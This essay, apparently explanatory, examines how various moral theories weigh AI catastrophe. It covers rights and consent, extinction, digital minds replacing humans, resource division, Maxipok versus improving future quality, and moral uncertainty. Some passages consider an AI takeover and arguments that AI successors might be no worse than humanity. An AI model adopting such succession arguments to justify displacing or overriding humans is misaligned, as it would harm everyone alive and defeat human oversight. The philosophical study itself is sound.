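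Views that do not allow adding up people's claims favour the ten patients, since each patient gains a near-certainty of survival while each citizen gains only one chance in two million. Some less strict views allow adding when the harms are similar enough. On these views, we should save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but no number of headaches outweighs a death. Curran argues that tiny risks of death are like headaches in this respect. If a child is choking across the road, a tiny risk of being hit by a car does not excuse a passer-by from helping.

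We could instead consider the complaints that people would have once the outcome was known. If each citizen's risk were independent of the others', the research would almost certainly save about 50 people, who would have complaints as strong as the patients'. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or no one, so the research would almost certainly save nobody. Curran therefore concludes that the patients still come first.

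If we followed this reasoning in a thousand such choices, we would save 10,000 patients and lose 50,000 other people in expectation. The reasoning also counts against much of public health. Suppose it costs $5 to protect one person with a bednet and $4,000 to save a life this way. Each person's risk of death then falls by only one in 800, which gives them a far weaker claim to help than a dying patient has. Anyone who would still buy the bednets has some reason to doubt the argument about AI.

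Curran's argument also applies only to decisions that change the risk slightly. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, a billion dollars of AI safety spending lowers each person's risk by one in 100,000, so each person's claim to it is weak. But each living person would have a strong complaint against a company that launched a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Contractualism can therefore treat a developer's choice as extremely serious even when it gives little weight to a donor's.

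Greaves and MacAskill try to persuade people who accept duties of this kind by arguing that ordinary moral restrictions give way when enough is at stake, as when a lie to a murderer would save ten people. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, traces their conflict with contractualists to this principle. Someone who refuses to add up small claims can agree about the lie, because each of the ten faces death, but deny that a vast number of tiny claims amounts to high stakes. Heikkinen therefore thinks supporters of strong longtermism would do better to argue against such views than to try to accommodate them.

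### Consent to the risk

On rights-based views, people have a right not to be killed, and many philosophers extend this to a right not to face a serious risk of death without consent. If a launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the people who decide to go ahead impose that risk on ten billion others.

A large expected benefit does not replace consent. In Bostrom's timing model, launching superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal condition, but a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if doing so would probably lengthen the patient's life. Contractualists who judge a choice only by people's prospects beforehand might permit the launch if it raised everyone's life expectancy and no safer option existed, but someone who believes in a right to refuse would not.

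A right to veto every risk would rule out driving and flying, so a plausible view has to allow small risks, or risks that come from practices that benefit everyone. A 20% risk of death is far higher than any risk people accept from strangers in ordinary life. A harder case is a risk of perhaps one in 10,000 combined with a good chance of curing most diseases. Unanimous consent is impossible among ten billion people, many of them children. A vote would be fairer than a decision by one company, but it is doubtful that a majority can waive a minority's right to life.

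Rights usually protect people more strongly against being killed than against being left to die, which favours delay. Some supporters of faster development reply that a ban actively keeps a cure from people, which goes beyond leaving them to die. This reply would be strong if the cure endangered only those who chose to take it, but it is weaker here because nobody has a right to a treatment that might also kill their neighbours.

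Views that emphasize duties, rights and the value of humanity add a different kind of stake. On these views, launching a transformative AI system can be wrong even if its expected results are excellent, and how wrong it is does not depend on how many digital minds might live in the Milky Way.

### Humanity as something to preserve

Other philosophers think that humanity's survival matters even if we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy. Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. If humans died out, so would singing, friendship, jokes and everything else we value that depends on human activity. Johann Frick argues that humanity has value in itself, and that the right response to that value is to sustain humanity.

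Views like these can make the stakes larger than they are on person-affecting views without making them astronomical. Suppose humanity's continuation is worth as much as the whole lives of ten billion people at welfare 10, or 100 billion units. If everyone alive died halfway through their lives, the loss would be 150 billion units instead of 50 billion. If everyone became infertile but lived happily to old age, it would be 100 billion instead of zero. Both figures stay the same whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ people would have lived later. Someone might also think that humanity's continuation and people's welfare can't be measured on a common scale.

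It is not obvious which feature of humanity has this value. Owen Clifton asks whether it could be rational activity, according to the abstract of his paper published by Queen's University. He reports the objection that the total view cannot explain why losing a utopia would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not. A dystopia of a trillion people at welfare 1, for instance, contains twice as much welfare as a utopia of ten billion people at 50. Rational activity might explain the difference, but AI systems might be capable of it too. If so, its value gives us no clear reason to prefer a human future to one in which AI systems replace us.

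### If AI minds replaced us

Suppose a superintelligent AI kills ten billion people halfway through their lives, a loss of 50 billion units of welfare. Digital minds then replace the 10¹⁴ future humans who would have lived at welfare 10. If there are just as many digital lives, at welfare 11, then on the total view replacing the future humans adds 100 trillion units, 2,000 times the loss from the killing. The digital minds need an average welfare of only 10.0005 for the two futures to be equally good. If there are 10¹⁸ of them, Newberry's estimate for digital lives on Earth, an average of about 0.001 is enough.

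Few people think this would make the killing acceptable, and on a rights-based view the killing would be among the worst wrongs possible. But anyone who uses the total view to show that AI risk has astronomical stakes has to take the result seriously. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, whereas a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) might settle them and create beings whose lives go well.

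Some people conclude that treating an AI takeover like an asteroid strike reflects a bias in favour of our own species. They argue that every generation gives way to another and we do not call this a catastrophe. They also argue that we cannot assume AI systems would use the universe worse than humans would, because we know too little about what those systems will want.

The comparison with generations leaves out that the successors would kill the people they replace, which children do not usually do. That matters a great deal for rights, but on the total view the killing lowers welfare by only 50 billion units. Someone who holds the total view would do better to reply that the successors might feel nothing. If there is a 50% chance that digital minds have welfare, and as many of them live as humans would have, they need an average welfare of about 20 to match the human future in expectation.

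In another reply, about how the successors would use their resources, a commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the kinds of beings an AI creates may matter much more than their number. The commenter also expects other humans who reflect carefully to reach values similar to the commenter's own, and notes that the richest people already devote much of their wealth to what they describe as altruism.

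This could make a large difference if the best uses of resources are far better than typical ones. Suppose they create 100 times as much value. A human civilisation that devoted 5% of its resources to them would then create nearly six times as much value as an AI civilisation that devoted none. But an AI civilisation that devoted 10% would do better than the human one. Our ignorance about AI values should therefore leave us very uncertain about which future would be better, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good. Creating good lives on a large scale probably takes deliberate effort, and we at least know that some humans would try.

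### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of no longer existing. People often conflate the two when they ask whether extinction would be bad. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death, but people disagree about whether the state that follows makes things worse.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. On further-loss views, the state of Being Extinct adds other losses, such as the loss of happy lives, art or unfinished science. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because humans damage nature so much. Torres applies these views to several ways in which superintelligence might end humanity.

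| View | AI persuades everyone to stop having children | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Very bad, and the permanent losses may be far worse than the deaths |
| Pro-extinctionist | Good, or at least better than survival | Very bad as a process, though the result is better than survival |

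An instant and painless death for everyone is a harder case for equivalence views, because whether it is bad depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Torres also argues that extinction could cause suffering that other disasters would not, because people who knew that nobody would survive could not console themselves that humanity would continue. This suffering would make the process of going extinct worse, even on the view that the state of being extinct is neutral.

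The views differ most about how bad it would be for the last survivors to die. Suppose a catastrophe has killed 99% of ten billion people. On an equivalence view, killing the remaining 100 million halfway through their lives would add a loss of 0.5 billion units. On the total view, if those survivors would have rebuilt civilisation, the loss also includes the 10¹⁵ units in the cautious estimate of the future.

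Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and still thinks that preventing a catastrophe that would cause human extinction is extremely important. So people can have a reason to worry about extinction even if they don't care about astronomical numbers of future people. This doesn't settle how much we should give up to reduce a small risk.

Torres also points out that people mean different things by "human extinction". Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include a superintelligent AI. Greaves and MacAskill include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. Under these definitions, humanity could survive the death of every human. Torres mostly sets this possibility aside by assuming that the AI has no moral value. Without that assumption, further-loss views disagree about how much would be lost, because happy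 digital minds could replace the lost welfare and perhaps the lost science, but not the particular human traditions that Scheffler describes.

### Would super-beneficiaries get everything?

Humans could also lose out without any violence. Super-beneficiaries, beings far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing, might have a stronger claim to almost everything we own. The philosopher Frank Hong argues that nearly every standard welfare-based theory favours a world containing only super-beneficiaries.

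He imagines that the resources for one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. If the human's welfare is 10, the swap raises total welfare from 10 to 10,000 and also raises the average, so it is an improvement on both the total and average views. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, reduces the gain without reversing it. If a life's value is the square root of its welfare, the swap still raises total value from about 3.2 to about 316. A critical-level view also favors the swap unless the critical level is at least 1,110, which is higher than each super-beneficiary's welfare of 1,000. Repeating the swap would eventually leave no humans.

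Strong person-affecting views block the argument, because replacing humanity makes no particular person better off. Hong rejects this response because such views leave us unable to rank most pairs of populations. He also wants a theory on which replacing humanity would be worse than keeping it, not merely impossible to rank against it.

His alternative, Group Prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It adds up the welfare of each group and then applies a function g that rises more and more slowly. If w_h is the total welfare of humans and w_s that of super-beneficiaries, the value of the world is

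g(w_h) + g(w_s)

Suppose g is the square root and super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from each unit of resources. If humans have x% of the resources, the value is √x + √(1,000 × (100 − x)). This is highest when super-beneficiaries have 1,000 times as many resources as humans, which leaves humans about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the optimal human share is about 0.01%. If g is a logarithm, the optimal human share is 50% in both cases.

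The choice of function also determines how much the human share matters. In the first case, the best division has a value of about 316.4 and giving super-beneficiaries everything has a value of 316.2, so losing humanity makes the world only 0.05% worse. With a logarithm, value falls without limit as either group's welfare approaches zero, and losing humanity would therefore outweigh any gain to super-beneficiaries. Hong shows that a theory based on welfare can favour keeping humans, but the strength of the conclusion depends on a function that he does not defend in detail.

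The theory also needs a way to decide what counts as a group. If everyone is in one group, it becomes the total view, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Dividing a group could also appear to create value. With a square root, a group with 1,000 units is worth about 32, but two groups with 500 each are worth about 45. Hong avoids this by treating worlds with different groups as impossible to rank. He admits that this has unwelcome results, including that creating a new group by oppressing some people would not make the world worse. The theory also cannot rank a world of humans alone against one that humans share with super-beneficiaries, so it gives us no reason to create them.

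MacAskill's Saturation View is another way to keep a place for humans. On this view, human experiences that differ from those of digital minds would still add value after copies of the best digital lives had stopped adding much.

### Dividing resources

Shulman and Bostrom defend a human share without a new theory of value. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. On the total view, the last option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that it might be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because a civilisation with advanced digital minds would be so rich. If the sun's output is two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, 0.01% of it is 200,000 times that energy.

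Hong's formula can also give 0.01%, but for a different reason. He thinks dividing resources makes the world better, whereas Shulman and Bostrom propose a bargain that people could accept while disagreeing about what makes the world better. The bargain is more robust because it does not depend on the shape of g or on how we define groups. But one side may later have the power, or what looks like a moral reason, to take the rest of the resources.

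Ordinary principles of fairness could provide that reason. Suppose a government pays ten billion humans a basic income of $10,000 a year, and 990 billion digital minds then qualify for equal payments. The same budget would then give everyone $100 a year. That might be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a person. If each digital mind also had a vote, humans would have 1% of the votes on whether to change the system.

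Deontological theories, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, give humans some protection. Many forbid taking other people's property and treat giving away one's own as generous but not required. But they do not settle who should own new resources, such as the energy of other stars, or who should receive public money.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing special rules for digital minds by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births or require parents to set aside money for each child. If people could copy themselves, they and their copies might have to share one vote. Rules like these do not discriminate against digital minds for running on computers. A rule that favored a human over a digital mind with the same needs, experiences and abilities would be much harder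 to defend, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that it might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

Developers could also design digital minds to support a protected share for humans. Shulman and Bostrom think this might be permissible, even though many people would object to engineering a child's preferences in the same way. Developers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and they might be able to add respect for humans without creating inner conflict.

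Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, are more worried about this kind of control. They describe Emma, an emulation of a human brain whose developers confine her, watch her and modify her goals to make her safe. Treating a human this way would seriously wrong them, and Bradley and Saad argue that the same holds for any AI system with a real chance of having morally important interests. They conclude there is a strong presumption against creating such systems until we know how to make them safe without mistreating them. Choosing a new mind's preferences before it exists seems less objectionable than changing them afterwards, since no one yet has goals to lose. But if developers cannot get the design right the first time, they may have to choose between altering a mind that objects and leaving humans' share unprotected.

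## Does the value lie in survival or in what follows?

How well humans and digital minds share the future matters only if they survive, so survival seems to be the first priority. Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that safety takes priority over speed on the total view, later turned this idea into a rule called Maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do the most impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A permanent dictatorship that destroyed most of humanity's potential would not be an OK outcome, but the rule gives no weight to making an acceptable future better.

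### Splitting survival from quality

Maxipok makes sense if nearly all surviving futures are about equally good. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They define it as the claim that possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth almost nothing and the other worth some very high amount, and that we can't bring about a future outside these clusters.

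To see what the rule leaves out, let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. P₀ and K₀ are the values if we do nothing special, and P₁ and K₁ are the values if we take some action. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth zero, the action gains

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first term is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better, given survival. If Dichotomy is true, the second term is always tiny.

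MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5%. If K₀ is 1, the change in expected value is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.04. The government makes the future 4% worse in expectation, yet it is the better choice under Maxipok. If the government removed a 20% risk, the net gain would be 15%. The right choice therefore depends on whether the reduction in risk outweighs the loss of value, and nobody can estimate either to within a few percentage points.

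The same split shows how much room there is for improvement. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that we have about an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving future would be about 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2% of the best future's value, while perfecting surviving futures, with the chance of survival still at 80%, would add 72%. The first three rows of the table use his figures, and the last shows the result if surviving futures are good by default.

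| Chance of survival | Quality if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

These ratios compare the size of the two problems and leave out how hard each is to solve. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving quality as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority. But on his figures, raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. He also points out that a world in need of rescue from extinction is probably badly run, so its future may be worse than average.

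### How one flaw could spoil the future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives the main argument for a low figure for quality. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, the one we would get if things went exceptionally well. A future falls short of this if having it for certain would be worse than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

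This standard is very demanding. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives in a peaceful solar system, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. Few people would risk this future on a coin flip. MacAskill and Moorhouse share that intuition, but they conclude that it is probably mistaken.

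One of their reasons is that a single error can remove most of a future's value, even if everyone living in it is content. A society might ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill galaxies with blissful minds that have no knowledge or friendships, which might matter more than bliss. People with many different moral views already see an error this serious in today's world, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, while people who care equally about everyone in the world point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

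Forethought illustrates this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose five factors are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of possible futures is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on every factor is worth 0.59, and lowering one score to 0.1 reduces its value to 0.066.

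The result depends heavily on how the factors combine. The next table compares Forethought's model with two alternatives. The last column gives the share of futures at least half as good as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

| How the five factors combine | Expected value | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Multiplied, always equal to each other | 0.17 | 13% |
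| Averaged, independent | 0.5 | 69% |

The truth could easily lie between these cases. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better than average on other moral questions, and some goods can partly make up for the lack of others.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model has no negative futures, even though a civilisation that spread suffering through space could easily be worse than extinction. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agrees that such futures matter and says the series left them out to keep its argument focused. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also notes that if there were hundreds of factors, work on quality would be astronomically more important than work on survival. With a hundred factors, the expected value falls to about 10⁻³⁰. That seems a better reason to distrust the model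 than to accept the conclusion, since the number of factors depends on how finely we divide them.

### When value grows with resources

Forethought's second argument does not depend on the product model. On the total view and others like it, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. A mostly great future therefore has to use most of the reachable galaxies very efficiently. If a civilisation used 80% of the resources at 60% of the best possible efficiency, it would achieve only 48% of the possible value.

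How narrow this makes the target depends on how much better the best uses are than likely ones. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may far exceed ordinary ones. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than physical intensity, and there are some signs that pleasure works similarly, which would make the gap smaller. Human experience may be a poor guide in any case, because people did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

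*Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether the best uses are more than a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses. The narrow-target argument requires only that a typical use be less than half as good as the best.

Even if the best use of resources were far more valuable than any other, futures of every quality would be possible if different groups divided up space. If one group put 10% of the resources to the best use and everyone else was a thousandth as efficient, the future would have about 10% of its possible value. If the first group had 20%, the future would have about 20%. A small change in who controls what could therefore matter a great deal. An extreme gap between the best use and the rest doesn't by itself rescue Maxipok, because it doesn't ensure that the future is either superb or nearly worthless.

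A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replies that if there are very many groups, their differences will average out and leave little to influence except survival. The differences would average out if the groups were independent. If a million such groups each had a 10% chance of finding the best use, the share that found it would almost certainly be between 9.9% and 10.1%. But a decision made before settlement could affect all the groups at once. If it raised each group's chance from 10% to 11%, the future would be about a tenth better.

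### When value has an upper limit

People who think a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as any possible future may believe that value has an upper limit. Forethought argues that most views that set such a limit are demanding too.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it may make little practical difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. Doubling our contribution would then nearly double the value we add, much as it would without a limit.

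The limit therefore has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough for us to get near it. The implications then depend on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose we measure good in common-sense utopias, each filling one star system, and x of them are worth x ÷ (x + 1). One utopia takes us halfway to the limit of 1. Now suppose civilisation fills all 10²² reachable star systems, and all goes well except in one, which is as bad as a utopia is good.

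If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so the future falls just short of being mostly great. With ten bad star systems, its value falls to 0.09. Nearly any future large enough to include a few bad places would not count as mostly great.

If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the formula, the future is worth almost exactly 1 in both cases. This is the only kind of view Forethought finds on which a mostly great future is fairly easy to reach. But it has its own strange implications, since a future in which a million galaxies of good exactly cancel a million galaxies of bad is worth zero, the same as extinction. Adding a utopia around a single star would raise that future's value to 0.5.

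When outcomes are uncertain, a view that sets a limit on the difference humanity makes can also favor an option that gives the world a lower chance of reaching some levels of value and no higher chance of reaching any other. And if badness has no limit, then on this view, as on the Saturation View, even a tiny chance of enough suffering can make human survival bad in expectation.

Forethought concludes that a view on which greatness is easy to reach is unlikely to be right, because only a narrow range of views imply this and they all face serious problems. This is a good reason for doubt, but the right view could still fall within that range. Someone might be more confident that a common-sense utopia is nearly ideal than that we should add up good and bad in a particular way, and could then reasonably accept the strange results of these views. Someone unsure whether value has a limit also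 needs a way to compare views on which it does with views on which it doesn't.

Moorhouse warns against reading too much into low percentages. A future worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best possible one could still be far better than today's world, and the joy in it would be real.

### Would people agree on what is best?

A narrow target is less of a problem if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks whether most people with power would come to know what is best and want to bring it about.

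People with different ultimate goals already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, because these help with almost any goal. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support better hospitals, but they might want to create completely different digital minds. Advanced technology would make this disagreement matter more, because people could pursue their ultimate goals directly.

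AI advisers could correct the mistakes about facts and logic that cause some of today's moral disagreement. But people might only ask for help getting what they already want, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Becoming richer may not make people want to do what is best either. In theory, people with enormous wealth run out of useful ways to spend it on themselves and turn to moral causes, but billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what Forethought estimates their wealth could earn. Some self-interested wishes, such as having more galaxies than a rival, have no natural limit.

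Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, people might discover them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to change. If not, we have little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with exactly the same ones after reflection.

The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who expects many groups' differences to average out is more hopeful about people who want to do whatever is right but are unsure what that is. The commenter argues that if these people pool their information, their credences in moral theories should move closer together. The mathematical results behind this argument usually assume that everyone has the same prior beliefs, which is doubtful in ethics. The commenter also accepts that pooling facts would not lead someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants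 to help cows to agree.

### What trade could achieve

People who disagree could each get most of what they want through trade. Suppose the majority wants a common-sense utopia and a minority accepts the total view. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other 20 billion or so galaxies to the minority, and both groups would get nearly everything they value.

Trade works less well if both groups want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Forethought guesses that if 1% of people are altruists, they would make up about 10% of the people with such unlimited goals. Even if all these altruists held the correct view and had an equal share of resources, the future would be only about 10% as good as it could be unless they found good trades. A shared project could sometimes satisfy both sides, for example by creating minds that are both blissful and wise.

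Groups might also threaten to create suffering to get more resources, as rival AI systems might. Suppose groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and everyone uses the rest perfectly. If bad things count 10 times as much as good ones, the top of MacAskill's draft range of 4 to 10, the future still has 89% of its possible value.

Trade would also fail if a few people held all the power and none of them had the right values, or if a majority banned what a minority valued most. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that trade matters only if few people have correct moral views and those people are still powerful, which seems an unlikely combination. This objection is strong if fulfilling the correct view takes most of the galaxies, but much weaker if it takes only a few, because a tiny minority could acquire that many.

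These arguments changed MacAskill's mind about how good the future would be if we survive. He first estimated that it would achieve less than 1% of its potential, then nearly 10%, and now 5–10%. This range is a judgement, not the output of a model, and the comparison with survival depends heavily on which figure is used. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising the quality of the future from 5% to 100% of its potential would add 76 times as much expected value as making survival certain, compared with 36 times if quality starts at 10%.

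### Could anything we do last?

Extinction lasts forever, but our influence on the quality of the future might fade, which seems to favour working on survival.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AI could make other changes last. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in several places. It could then check later versions against the original to make sure their goals had not changed. Leaders who did not age could stay in power indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first might keep them forever.

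A regime would not need all this technology at the start. Ten years in power might let it secure another twenty, and those twenty might let it secure forty more. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

He also argues that doubts about lasting influence would weaken the case for some work on survival. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing a takeover has lasting value only if we can predict that a human civilisation would be better. Similarly, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop civilisation if humans went extinct, and gives about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. If both chances were 50% and any replacement civilisation would be as good as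 ours, preventing human extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it first seems.

An AGI's values could still drift. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* who hopes for moral agreement also suggests that new evidence might change what the AGI's concepts mean, or that occasional random choices might let society escape its control. Stored copies would help detect such changes, but even the original would have to apply its constitution to situations its makers never imagined.

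*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that some effects could last but finds no evidence that we can predict whether they would be good or bad. Immortal leaders, for example, might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than anyone alive today. This is a fair objection to confident claims about immortality or space treaties. It is a weaker objection to the case for preventing a global dictatorship, since people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be cruel, and nobody could replace them if they were.

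### Is Maxipok still a useful rule?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on *Against Maxipok*, says that MacAskill and Assadi attack too strong a version of the rule. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so one case where it fails does not refute it. Cotton-Barratt would instead judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow. He also thinks a weaker form of Dichotomy is plausible, in which most changes that permanently move us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had.

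If he is right, most such changes are existential catastrophes, so preventing them already falls under Maxipok. Preventing a permanent dictatorship, for example, would count as work on survival in Bostrom's sense. The two sides would then disagree mainly about smaller permanent losses, like the 5% loss in the world-government case.

Maxipok also has a practical advantage. As another commenter notes, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia* doubts that we need to answer these questions yet. On this view, we should make AI safe and put well-intentioned people in charge of it, and they can work out what is best later. This advice is reasonable only if nobody makes irreversible decisions in the meantime.

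A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argues that we should improve society steadily instead of aiming at a narrow target that we will probably miss. MacAskill similarly proposes that we aim for what he calls viatopia, a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes major decisions carefully without committing to any particular ideal.

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests some ways to keep options open, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. A renewal clause could make the world government a net gain. If the clause reduced the expected loss of value from 5% to 0.5% and the government still removed the 1% risk of extinction, the net gain would be 0.5%.

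## Does moral uncertainty reduce the expected stakes?

Under the rule of expected moral value, moral uncertainty mostly doesn't reduce the stakes to an ordinary size, even though several theories imply that they are not astronomical. Someone who doubts a theory on which the stakes are astronomical multiplies them by their credence in that theory, and few people's credences are low enough to make the result modest. The stakes fall much further only if the person also gives weight to a theory that assigns the same outcomes a similarly large value with the opposite sign.

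Let c₁, c₂ and so on be someone's credences in the theories, and V₁, V₂ and so on the values those theories assign. The expected stakes between outcomes A and B are

c₁ × [V₁(A) − V₁(B)] + c₂ × [V₂(A) − V₂(B)] + …

This sum makes sense only if the theories share a common scale. Philosophers disagree about how to find one, but we can assume for now that we have one.

Greaves and Ord defend the rule by analogy with ordinary risks. People lock their bikes even if the chance of theft on a given day is below 5%, because losing a bike is much worse than the trouble of locking it. Similarly, a theory that someone thinks unlikely can determine what they should choose if the stakes are much higher under that theory than under the others.

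### Dilution, silence and cancellation

The table gives the value of human survival compared with extinction on four views, and two people's credences in each view. Nihilism here is the view that no outcome is better than any other.

| View | Value of survival | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Person-affecting | 1 | 60% | 51% |
| Nihilism | 0 | 30% | 30% |
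| Opposed to survival | −1,000,000 | 0% | 9% |
| Expected value | – | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |

The first person gives the total view a 10% chance, so the expected stakes are a tenth of that view's figure but 100,000 times the person-affecting view's. Uncertainty has therefore reduced the expected stakes if this person used to be sure of the total view, but greatly increased them if this person used to be sure that only existing people count. Credence in the total view would have to fall to about one in 1.7 million before it contributed no more than the person-affecting view does.

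Dilution still matters in practice. On the total view, raising ten billion living people from welfare 10 to 12 justifies at most a one-in-50,000 risk of losing a future worth 10¹⁵ units. With 10% credence in the total view and 90% in person-affecting views, the limit rises tenfold, to about one in 5,000, because the gain to the living matters on every view, but the lost future matters only on the total view. This limit is still far stricter than those in Bostrom's person-affecting models.

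Giving some credence to nihilism lowers the expected stakes without changing moral priorities. If the first person gave up nihilism and divided that 30% between the other two views in proportion to their existing credences, the expected stakes would rise from 100,000 to about 143,000. But the stakes of every other moral choice would rise by the same proportion, so their ranking would stay the same. Greaves and Ord note that this holds even for someone 99.9% sure that all options are equally good, since the ranking depends only on the remaining 0.1%. "Probably nothing matters" is therefore a poor reason to neglect AI in favour of another moral cause. It could be a reason to give morality less weight against one's own comfort, if self-interest would still count when nothing mattered morally.

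A theory on which options cannot be compared causes more trouble than one on which they are equal. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the other 0.01% to a view on which benefits to different people are never comparable. On that view, saving a hundred lives is neither better nor worse than curing another person's headache. The view permits us to assign any values to these two benefits, including ones that make the headache matter a trillion times more, so even a 0.01% credence in it would leave the whole choice undecided. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should scale the assigned values so that they vary no more widely than utilitarianism's do. Saving the lives is then the better option whichever values we assign. Without such a fix, a small credence in the person-affecting views that leave most pairs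 of populations unranked could make the expected stakes of AI impossible to state.

The second person has moved 9 points from the person-affecting view to one on which survival is as bad as it is good on the total view. This cancels most of the expected stakes, which fall from about 100,000 to about 10,000. The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. If one more point moved to the opposed view, the expected value of survival would be about half a unit, and another point would make it about −10,000. Hardly anyone can tell a 9% credence from an 11% one by introspection. A person in this position should conclude that they don't know whether survival is good in expectation, not that it matters little.

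### Why the total view tends to win in large populations

Most of the total view's familiar rivals cannot cancel it in this way. Greaves and Ord study three choices: adding one person whose welfare is positive but below average, accepting a small risk of extinction to benefit the living, and paying to settle other planets. In the first, the loss on the rival views shrinks towards zero as the population grows, while the gain on the total view stays the same. In the other two, the value at stake grows without limit on the total view but not on the rival views. So for any credence in the total view above zero, there is a population size beyond which expected moral value gives the same ranking as the total view.

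Suppose we could add one person at welfare 4 to a population of N people with an average of 10. On the total view, this gains 4 units whatever N is. On the average view, it lowers the average by 6 ÷ (N + 1). Take someone with 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and let one unit of average welfare count as much as a million units of total welfare. Adding the person is then worth

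0.01 × 4 − 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 6 ÷ (N + 1)

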